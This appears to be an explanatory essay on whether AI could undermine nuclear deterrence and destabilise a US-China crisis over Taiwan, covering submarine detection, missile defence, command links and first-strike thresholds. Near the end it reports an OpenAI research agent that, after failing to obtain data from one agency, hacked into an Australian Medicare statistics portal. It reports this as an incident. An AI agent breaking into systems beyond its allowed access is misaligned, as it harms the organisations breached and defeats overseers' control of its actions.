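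Fuhrmann and Kreps estimate the effect of past violent conflict at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and a later team obtained the same figures from their data and code. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past conflict clearly matters, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

Attacks meant to delay a nuclear weapons programme are rare. There were 16 between 1942 and 2007, most of them during wars already under way. They include Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway and Iraqi bombing of Iran's unfinished Bushehr power station in the 1980s. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps count only the two Israeli raids as peacetime strikes. But some cases are hard to classify, such as the American missile strike on an Iraqi enrichment plant in January 1993, nearly two years after the Gulf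 War.

Several other attacks almost happened. According to Fuhrmann, Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African nuclear plant. During the 1994 crisis over North Korea's nuclear programme, American Defense Secretary William Perry was prepared to risk war.

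The 2010 study concludes that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deters attackers. This seems to conflict with the individual cases. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military losses it expected, and India worried about international condemnation. One likely explanation is that the study counts attacks that leaders considered as well as those they carried out, so a plan abandoned for fear of retaliation still counts as a case. The study also covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it cannot show whether nuclear retaliation deters attackers.

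Iran later became a test of these findings. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack was less likely than the press implied, though they did not rule one out. They noted that neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran, and they doubted that bombing would work against scattered and possibly secret sites. Israel exchanged missile fire with Iran in 2024, so the condition of earlier open conflict had been at least partly met by the time Israel attacked in 2025. Their doubts about what bombing could achieve have held up better than their estimate of how likely an attack was.

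### When the target already had nuclear weapons

Far fewer cases involve targets that could strike back with nuclear weapons. Apart from the American debates of the 1950s, the clearest is the Soviet Union's confrontation with China in 1969. China had tested a hydrogen bomb two years earlier but still had a small arsenal. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March, and in August Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear forces. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on them. China agreed to border talks that autumn, and the Soviet Union did not carry out the attack.

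Fuhrmann judges that Soviet leaders seriously contemplated a preventive strike on China's nuclear programme, while Burr and Richelson leave open whether the Soviet threat was sincere. The threat helped bring China into negotiations but did not end the programme.

Libya wanted to bomb Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona in retaliation for the Osirak raid but found no partner. Iraq fired Scud missiles at the plant during the 1991 Gulf War and missed. Iraq was already at war, so its attack is weak evidence of whether a state at peace would strike a nuclear-armed rival to prevent a future shift in power.

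The Cuban missile crisis came closest to nuclear war, and it began with a secret Soviet attempt to change the nuclear balance. In 1962 the United States had many more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could quickly and cheaply bring American cities within reach by placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba. He also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and historians still disagree about which motive mattered more. Khrushchev meant to reveal the missiles once they were in place, but an American spy plane photographed them in October. His plan was close to the fait accompli that Debs and Monteiro describe.

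The Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara doubted that the missiles changed the military balance much, though Kennedy thought tolerating them would be politically disastrous. Air strikes could not guarantee the destruction of every missile, and the Soviet Union might respond by attacking West Berlin. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even. American leaders did not know that Soviet troops on the island had tactical nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

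The deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis worked partly because the Soviet Union could ship home the missiles that threatened to shift the balance of power, and American aircraft could watch them leave. Copies of an AI model would be much harder to track.

### How much the record says about two nuclear powers

None of these cases involved one nuclear-armed state attacking another to stop it from becoming stronger. Deterrence probably explains part of this, but there have been very few real tests. Suppose the American debates after 1949, the Cuban crisis and the Soviet threats of 1969 count as three, each with the same independent chance of ending in an attack. Even if that chance had been 63 per cent, all three would have ended without an attack about one time in 20. With ten peaceful episodes instead of three, a 26 per cent chance of attack in each would give the same one-in-20 result.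 The record therefore rules out near-certain war but is consistent with a substantial risk.

The cases are also a biased sample. A government that expects an attack may hide its programme, seek an ally's protection or never start, so the programmes historians can study are partly those whose leaders thought they could avoid an attack. The record of attacks therefore understates how often states had a motive to attack. Records of internal discussions can overstate it, because officials discuss many attacks they would never carry out. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed the White House discussions about China as just talk. The sample is also biased towards crises that ended without catastrophe, since a full nuclear war over Cuba might have left few historians to study it.

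Two of Fuhrmann and Kreps's predictors of attack apply whether the United States or China is the attacker. The two countries fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and their foreign policy interests diverge. A third predictor, an autocratic target, applies only if the United States attacks, because China would be attacking a democracy. Every state without nuclear weapons whose facilities came under attack in Fuhrmann's survey was autocratic. The statistics cannot show how far either country's nuclear arsenal would offset these risks.

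Most of the nuclear cases also involve a strong state trying to stop a weaker one from catching up. A China alarmed by an American lead in AI would be the weaker state, in a position closer to Khrushchev's in 1962. He tried to narrow the American nuclear advantage quickly by placing missiles in Cuba rather than by attacking the United States, and war nearly followed. The comparison is imperfect because Khrushchev was trying to strengthen a weak deterrent, whereas China might fear losing its deterrent. None of the nuclear-armed states in these cases expected a rival's new technology to take away its ability to retaliate, so the cases offer little guidance on what a government that expected this would do.

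## Whether AI could take away a rival's ability to retaliate

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes this claim and points out that it is true only if superintelligence can undermine nuclear deterrents. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would remove a rival's deterrent, from "subnuclear dominance", which would leave it in place. A state could gain subnuclear dominance through, for example, a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure.

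Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why declining states may attack, doubts that dominance below the nuclear level would help much against a nuclear power. His essay is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND and Perry World House collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The United States has far more money, soldiers and warheads than North Korea, yet it can't safely invade the country or make it give up its bomb. Fearon compares great-power conflicts before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. Nuclear weapons made them more like auctions, won by the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. If that remains true, an American lead in AI would shift power much less than talk of a decisive advantage implies, and China would have less reason to fight a preventive war over it.

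### What a disarming first strike would need

Nuclear states protect their weapons by making them hard to find, hard to destroy or quick to launch. Missile submarines hide at sea for months. Russia and China also move missiles between hiding places on large trucks. Silos cannot move, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and the missiles inside can launch within minutes. Bombers can disperse or stay airborne in a crisis. Leaders send orders to all these forces through command bunkers, aircraft, satellites and several kinds of radio link.

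In a 2025 article for *Foreign Affairs*, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined whether AI could defeat these protections. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, they say an attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the links that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences that stop whatever the rival launches.

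*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case that AI could take away a rival's ability to retaliate. Pimpale accepts that the attacker would have to sink the victim's submarines, hit its missile trucks and silos, intercept surviving missiles, and prevent it from launching on warning (before the first warhead lands), all at nearly the same time. A missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, though one fired from a nearby submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes. Pimpale thinks that cost, rather than physics, has made a disarming strike infeasible, and that AI could remove that obstacle by the mid-2030s.

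### Why destroying most of the warheads is not enough

Suppose a country has 100 warheads and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. On average, five survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. To have even a 50 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.3 per cent against each warhead. A 90 per cent chance would require about 99.9 per cent.

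Missile defence would improve those odds. If it had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each surviving warhead, the chance that none got through would rise from 0.6 per cent to about 61 per cent. The attacker would still face about a 39 per cent chance of at least one nuclear explosion on its territory.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Real warheads share submarines, radio links and software, so one success by the attacker can eliminate many of them together. The average number of survivors can stay the same while the chance of a completely successful attack changes enormously:

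| What the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying or disabling | Average number of surviving warheads | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 100 warheads, independently | 5 | 0.6% |
| Each of ten submarines carrying ten warheads, independently | 5 | 60% |
| A single link on which all 100 warheads depend | 5 | 95% |

When all 100 warheads depend on one link, the attacker faces all of them one time in 20 and no retaliation otherwise. A weakness shared by all of a country's forces therefore threatens its deterrent more than a gradual improvement in the enemy's accuracy does. Keeping several types of weapon, with separate ways of sending orders to each, guards against such a weakness.

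A single flaw can also make many of the attacker's strikes fail together. Suppose its tracking system allows a 99.9 per cent success rate against each of 100 warheads, but there is a 10 per cent chance that decoys have fooled the whole system. The chance of destroying every warhead is then about 81 per cent, and better aim alone could not raise it above 90 per cent.

Strategists disagree about whether an attacker would insist on destroying a rival's entire nuclear arsenal. According to Winter-Levy, most academic theorists think that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would do unbearable damage. American policymakers have long placed more value on limiting the damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. How much loss a government would accept is a political question that no AI system can settle. A country already ahead in AI would probably accept little loss,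 because it would be risking its cities for a degree of control it might not need.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it and adds noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI could help navies find them by combining faint clues that reveal little separately, such as sonar recordings, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, wakes on satellite radar images and intercepted messages.

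Pimpale imagines a large fleet of radar satellites to detect submarines' wakes, along with laser satellites that could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028. Since satellites would detect each submarine only briefly, underwater drones would have to follow it continuously. Current drones struggle to operate on their own, but Pimpale expects AI research to reduce this problem.

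Recent technical studies give more reason to doubt that new technology will expose missile submarines. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez examines quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and finds no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are survivable today. Sanchez finds a real but incremental improvement only in the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that the sensors and drones that threaten missile submarines can also protect them by detecting their hunters. Winter-Levy reports that Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. These findings are less reassuring about detection methods that a superintelligence might invent than about known ones.

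China has more reason than the United States to worry about its missile submarines. Analysts generally consider Chinese submarines noisier than American ones, and the Chinese submarines must pass between islands to reach the open Pacific. The Soviet Union had similar problems from the 1960s to the 1980s, when its submarines were louder than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy tracked them well for a time, though Winter-Levy says never well enough for a disarming strike. Russia and China can keep their submarines in defended waters near home. Fearon also relays a suggestion from a colleague, Andrew Lim, that countries could put missile submarines in lakes, with the United States using Lake Superior, Russia using Lake Baikal and China using Qinghai Lake.

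Mobile launchers on land may be easier to find. Strategist Paul Bracken's FPRI report *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argued that advanced technology was making the United States and others increasingly able to attack them. American satellites and listening posts probably already collect more data than human analysts can review. An AI system could learn what the launchers look like, partly from photographs of parades in Beijing, and search all of that data for them.

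But the attacker also has to know where a launcher will be when the weapon arrives. For example, a truck moving at 60 km an hour could be anywhere within 30 km after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. The area is about 310 square kilometres after ten minutes and about 3 after one minute. Most unclassified models assume that the attacker bombards the whole area the truck could have reached with nuclear warheads. A good sighting just before launch is of limited use against a moving truck unless the attacker can either keep watching it and redirect missiles in flight, or fire from much closer. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, as would an AI that had learned the drivers' habits.

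The defender can take countermeasures without matching the attacker's AI, and many of them are cheap. Crews can hide launchers in tunnels, cover stretches of road with netting, build decoys and drive faster. In a crisis the defender could also attack the satellites, though that would be highly provocative.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that more data and faster computers will not reliably expose hidden forces. Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains the two reasons. First, some of the data will be wrong because of faulty sensors or deliberate deception, and the data alone cannot show which parts to trust. Second, many pictures of the battlefield can fit the same readings. Extra readings rule some out, but the computation needed to combine everything can grow faster than the supply of computing power, so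 the answer may come too late to use in planning an attack.

Lin adds that the results about computation apply to the worst cases, and real battlefields may be easier. Computers can also often find an approximate answer much faster than they can find the best one. These qualifications should help an ordinary commander more than someone planning a disarming strike, because the defender can deliberately make its forces a hard case, and a single submarine missing from an approximate map may carry 200 warheads.

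The defender also knows its own forces better and can test decoys against them in advance. Geist expects AI to improve such deception so much that it could act as a "fog of war machine". Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* presents this idea as a reason nuclear deterrence may hold. Hendrycks and colleagues list the same machine among possible superweapons because it could hide a country's intentions as well as its missiles.

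### Shooting down what survives

A missile defence system would have to track warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish them from decoys and hit them, all in under half an hour. AI could predict their paths faster and help tell them apart from decoys. But the AI would need good data on the decoys, and a rival could hide its decoy designs or stage misleading missile tests.

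The United States is already trying to build a much larger shield. The most contentious part of President Trump's Golden Dome programme is a fleet of satellites meant to ram missiles while their engines are still burning. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) models how many satellites this would take against different adversaries. The number grows quickly because satellites in low orbit keep moving, and only a small share can reach a given launch site at any moment. If a rival doubles the number of missiles it can fire at once from one region, the United States needs roughly twice as many satellites. Winter-Levy says Washington is discussing whether to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on defences that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

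Pimpale thinks AI could make missile defense cheaper than the missiles it stops. In one of Pimpale's examples, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender has to spend ten times as much as its rival. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the rival would have to spend ten times as much as the defender.

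That example requires a hundredfold fall in the price of interceptors, but Pimpale forecasts roughly a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware, which would only bring the two prices level. Even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve by automating office work alone. Research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending at two launch companies that Pimpale examines, so if AI eliminated those costs, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper components and assembly. Pimpale argues that it could, because much of the price of components also pays for skilled work. For example, a device that helps a satellite work out which way it is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

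The argument also depends on only one side's costs falling. China's best models trail America's by months, so AI would soon make Chinese missiles and decoys cheaper too. A shield takes years to build, and everyone can see it going up. The United States would need a much larger lead in AI than it has now to stay ahead for all of that time.

Even a perfect shield against missiles would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. A country could also release drones near a port or smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory in advance. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields in 2025, and that huge volumes of drugs cross borders despite great efforts to stop them. These methods could preserve deterrence, but a bomb hidden abroad would be much harder for a government to control than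 one in a silo.

### Cutting the command links

Winter-Levy considers a cyber attack on the links between leaders and their nuclear forces the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. An intruder might blind the satellites and radars that detect a launch, or delay the order to retaliate while missiles destroyed the submarines and trucks. A cyber attack could also cause the kind of common failure that made the attack in the last row of the table so effective. AI systems have become much better at finding software flaws, though defenders can use them to find and repair the same flaws.

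The American command network alone has more than 150 separate systems. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) argues that modernising it will take better governance and more resilience as well as new equipment. The best-known protection is an air gap, which physically disconnects a system from outside networks. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, still reached machines with no internet connection. Fearon recommends stricter air gaps and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. Using a mix of software and radio frequencies also makes it less likely that one flaw will disable the whole network.

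Cutting a government off from its nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that an attack had destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be gone. Communications outages are also usually temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side restored contact.

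An attacker could not try out its malware on the real network, because discovery might look like the start of a nuclear attack. It would have to practise on a copy built from incomplete intelligence. Pimpale also thinks that outright hacking of the warning systems is unlikely, but that AI could find flaws that an attacker could use to confuse or delay them.

### Limits that might bind even a superintelligence

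These countermeasures all assume an opponent that people can roughly understand. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of "unknown unknowns" and recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. The next day, Leo Szilard read his remarks and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Since a leading physicist could be so wrong about his own field, claims about what superintelligence can't do deserve some suspicion.

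Fearon tries to list things that even a superintelligence could not do. It would still have to obey the laws of physics. It could not predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in private, at least until the order goes out. Nor could it reliably predict events that depend on countless small interactions, such as whether it will rain in Beijing on a certain day next year. Fearon cites Geist and Moon's working paper *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which also looks for limits in physics and computational complexity.

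These limits on prediction protect a deterrent only partly. If a missile truck chooses its route at random, a rival can't predict where it will go next, but a satellite overhead can still detect it. Finding a submarine likewise depends on detecting any traces it leaves now, not on making a long-range forecast.

Fearon's strongest argument is that an attacker could never rehearse a whole disarming strike. Thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people would have to work together the first time, while the enemy did its best to interfere. The attacker could test the parts, for example by hunting its own submarines, but it would have no good way to estimate the chance of a shared flaw like the deceived tracking system described earlier. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A leader who had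 come to trust a superintelligence through years of correct advice might, so this obstacle is more psychological than technical.

Fearon uses an imaginary exchange to answer the objection that nobody can know the limits of what superintelligence could do. If AI can break into command systems, states can disconnect them. If it can then brainwash the officers, Fearon has no answer, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's five worst problems by then. People who are allowed to invent a new power for AI after every reply can't lose the argument, but it gives them no basis for a sensible policy. If superintelligence really had no limits, Fearon argues, the only rational course would be to destroy all such research everywhere. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because no safeguard could ensure that one's own leaders used it well.

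This reply weakens the case for racing, but it does not show that deterrence will survive, and it does little to reassure a government that fears its rival has found something new. A commentary from LawAI argues that the winner of the race will not rule the world if AGI leaves deterrence intact, and that if AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take great risks to save it, whoever is ahead.

### Whether countermeasures would arrive in time

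Most of the reassuring arguments assume that the threatened country has time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt. If it does, a deterrent that is secure in the long run could still be vulnerable for a few months or years.

The danger depends partly on what kind of breakthrough comes first. A country can't secretly fill the oceans with sensors or put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, so its rivals would have time to respond. But a sudden improvement in software that reads existing satellite images and intercepted signals would show no outward sign, and China might not know that its missile trucks had become easier to find. The country with the breakthrough would still need to check the results, revise its war plans and persuade its leaders to gamble on them, which Winter-Levy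 expects to take much longer than the technical advance. Rapid AI progress would still leave the rival less time to discover and correct its vulnerability.

The quickest ways to restore a deterrent are often the riskiest. New submarines take many years to build, but a government can almost immediately order launch on warning, disperse its mobile missiles or let junior commanders fire without further orders. Each step would make a disarming strike less likely to succeed but would also raise the risk that an accident or a false alarm starts a nuclear war.

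## How the race could make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous

Governments decide whether to fight based on what they believe about a rival's AI, and those beliefs may be wrong. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that how fast leaders expect AGI to arrive matters more for deterrence than the actual pace of progress.

Leaders have little solid evidence to base such beliefs on. In *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI drew on interviews with senior national security experts, none of whom felt confident predicting AI's effects. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told the team that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

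Pruet and colleagues also imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster, so that ten years of research brings a century of progress. Before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines first went to sea, detection science would already be 50 years ahead of the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, but a Chinese admiral could make the same calculation for China's noisier submarines.

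Official statements can add to the alarm. CIA Director John Ratcliffe publicly compared advanced AI models to nuclear weapons, according to the OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Even foreign governments that doubt the comparison may worry about what Washington would do if US officials believed it.

Mueller does not conclude that war is likely. China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Even leaders who feel threatened would still have to decide that force would help, and Mueller points out that states are often hostile to each other but rarely go to war. A crisis is dangerous because it can quickly change leaders' minds about whether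 force would help.

### When each side fears the other will strike first

Crisis instability exists when each side in a confrontation gains by striking first. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated how fear alone can cause it. A householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may realise this, and either may fire in self-defence. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

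Suppose a country would suffer a loss of 100 if its rival struck first, but only 50 if it struck first itself, because its attack would destroy some of the weapons its rival could fire back. If the crisis passes without an attack, it loses nothing. If the chance that the rival will strike is q, the expected loss from waiting is 100q. The country therefore does better to strike when 100q is more than 50, or when q is above 0.5.

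Now suppose the country is behind in AI and will lose 20 by waiting even if no attack comes, because its rival's lead keeps growing. The expected loss from waiting becomes 100q + 20(1 − q), or 20 + 80q. The country strikes when this is more than 50, so the threshold for q falls to 0.375.

Each government's fear can increase the other's, because q depends partly on how frightened the rival is. Suppose each government sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival has already decided to attack, and another 10 per cent chance that the rival is nervous enough to strike first in response to a 30 per cent risk. Then q is 0.4. A government with a threshold of 0.5 would wait, but one with a threshold of 0.375 would strike, even though it would have preferred peace and its rival probably would have too.

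The growing AI lead harms only the country that is behind. The country ahead gains by waiting, and if that gain is also worth 20, its own threshold rises to about 0.58. But if it understands that its rival now has reason to strike, it will be almost certain that an attack is coming and will want to strike first, despite what it would gain by waiting.

In general, if a state loses F by striking first, S by being struck first and L by waiting in peace, the threshold is (F − L) ÷ (S − L). S is 100 throughout the table.

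| Cost of striking first | Loss from waiting if no attack comes | Strike when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.375 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.17 |
| 95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 95 | 20 | 0.94 |
| 95 | 40 | 0.92 |

The bottom three rows describe countries with a secure ability to retaliate. Striking first barely reduces the damage they would suffer, so even a large loss from waiting hardly changes the decision. AI makes a crisis much less stable only if leaders also think a first strike would spare them great harm. Rendall and colleagues note that fears of a disarming strike could make governments quick to strike even if the fears were unjustified, because leaders act on their own estimates.

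If the loss from waiting reaches 50 in the top half of the table, the threshold falls to zero and the country attacks even if it is sure its rival won't, which is the motive for preventive attack. For smaller losses, the country attacks only if something else raises q above the threshold. On an ordinary day, each government puts the chance of an imminent attack close to zero, so it makes no difference whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.375. A crisis over Taiwan could raise q enough within hours for that difference to matter.

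### What a frightened government might do with its nuclear forces

A government that doubts its deterrent will probably try to repair it before considering an attack. Fearon expects deterrence to survive AGI, but still thinks AI-assisted targeting or missile defence could lead to arms racing and dangerous changes in how countries control their weapons.

The most obvious fix is to build more warheads, so that more survive an attack. China was doing this well before the current race. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 600 warheads in 2024 and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. A rival can't easily tell whether a larger arsenal is for retaliation or for a first strike, so it may build more warheads in response. Putting several warheads on one missile in a silo also gives each side more reason to fire first, because a single attacking warhead might destroy them all.

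A policy of launching on warning would take effect much faster. If China adopted it, an American attack would hit empty silos. In the example, the American loss from striking first might rise from 50 to 80, so the United States would strike only if q exceeded 0.8. But q would now include the chance that China launched by mistake. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. An officer who believed that AI had made a small, precise attack on command links possible could not use that reasoning to dismiss the warning.

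Dispersal can look like preparation for an attack, because a country planning a first strike might also send its submarines to sea and its bombers into the air. Its rival has to guess whether the move is defensive. Moving the weapons also causes accidents. In the 1960s the United States kept some bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board, so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. One crashed in Spain in 1966 and another in Greenland in 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but both scattered plutonium, and the United States stopped the flights after the second.

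Finally, a government that expects to lose contact with its forces can let commanders fire without further orders. The forces can then still fire if an attack cuts the command links, but the decision is left to people who may know very little about what is happening. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost touch with Moscow. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

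Governments could also hand part of the decision to AI. Rendall and colleagues think this might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, even though several nuclear powers have given assurances that people will stay in charge. An AI could be less prone to panic than an officer, but it might also miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an adversary might manipulate it.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

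During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, the US military came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a mistake involving AI. An intelligence report had claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

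*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the military's standard format, and the result looked like any other intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying evidence and stopped the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

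The account rests on four people whom CNN did not name. Three senior Democratic senators have asked for investigations, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened. They also asked about a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system reportedly used outdated maps.

One of CNN's sources said the false report had "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the mistake could have led to human extinction. Both claims leave out several decisions that would have had to come first. China would have had to respond to the boarding with force, the United States would have had to escalate, and both would have had to keep escalating.

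Earlier American mistakes of this kind did not lead to war. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used outdated maps and misidentified the building. Mueller assumes that wars do not start by accident, and thinks the historical evidence for this is strong. But China was much weaker in the 1990s, and neither incident took place during a confrontation over Taiwan. Even if an accident can't start a war by itself, it can raise each side's estimate of q.

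In this case, AI added another source of error and made the error look trustworthy. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that using AI across military systems may give leaders false confidence in their information. That could happen even if people make every launch decision, because their information comes from sensors and analysts far from the nuclear forces.

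The race contributed to the conditions for the error over the ship. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to speed up military use of AI. Officials reason that the United States must not fall behind in case it has to fight China, according to CNN's story, excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Schuler says that different parts of the military use different AI systems, with no single standard for checking their output. People caught the error over the ship because they had time to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may shorten the time available to respond and make failures harder to correct.

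### A break-in that no government ordered

Another episode, in June 2026, showed how a government could face an apparent foreign attack that no state had ordered. An AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards on public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent failed to get private data from one Australian agency, then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It took both public and private data, but the government said none of it was personal.

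The Australian authorities did not notice the breach. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff first looked at the email about a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, more than three months after the break-in.

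Australia is an American ally, the data were not very sensitive, and its government treated the breach as a company's failure. China might have reacted differently if the same agent had entered one of its government networks while the two countries' navies faced each other near Taiwan. Chinese investigators could have traced the intrusion to a leading American AI company with ties to the US military. Washington could have denied ordering it, but Beijing might not have believed the denial, since governments also deny real spying operations. For several weeks, Washington would also have had no explanation to send through the two governments' new channel for AI incidents, because OpenAI had apparently not yet noticed the breach.

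Slow detection also has a calming effect, because a country does not retaliate for a break-in it has not noticed. The danger is greatest if the victim discovers the break-in during a crisis and has to decide at once whether it is preparation for an attack. Rendall and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, that a country may enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already crippled some of its forces, and so overestimate its chance of winning.

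Fearon sees a modest benefit in such uncertainty. If both countries suspect that the other has penetrated their systems, neither can be sure that a complicated operation will work, and both may hesitate to start one. The benefit lasts only while the suspicion is roughly equal. If one country's AI could clean its own networks and disable the other's, that country might become more confident of a quick victory.

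### Why Taiwan brings these dangers together

The United States and China already have reasons to strike early in a war over Taiwan. American aircraft and ships operate from bases in Japan and Guam, well within range of Chinese missiles. If China expected the United States to defend Taiwan, it would have reason to hit those bases before the aircraft and ships could disperse. Fearon notes that this vulnerability is already a big problem with current technology, and that AGI could help China disable American forces early in an attack.

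AI has already made some of this targeting work easier. According to Schuler, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had stopped a user linked to Iran from using Claude models to track American naval positions from public information. China's military has far better sources than public information.

Better targeting would also help the defenders. An invasion force has to cross at least 130 km of sea, and Fearon expects AI to favour the side that can fire at exposed attackers. The United States and its partners could protect their own missiles by moving and hiding them, as nuclear states do, if they had time to prepare. Striking conventional forces could also raise nuclear fears, because some Chinese missile units operate both nuclear and conventional weapons. An American attack on their launchers or command posts might look like the start of a disarming strike.

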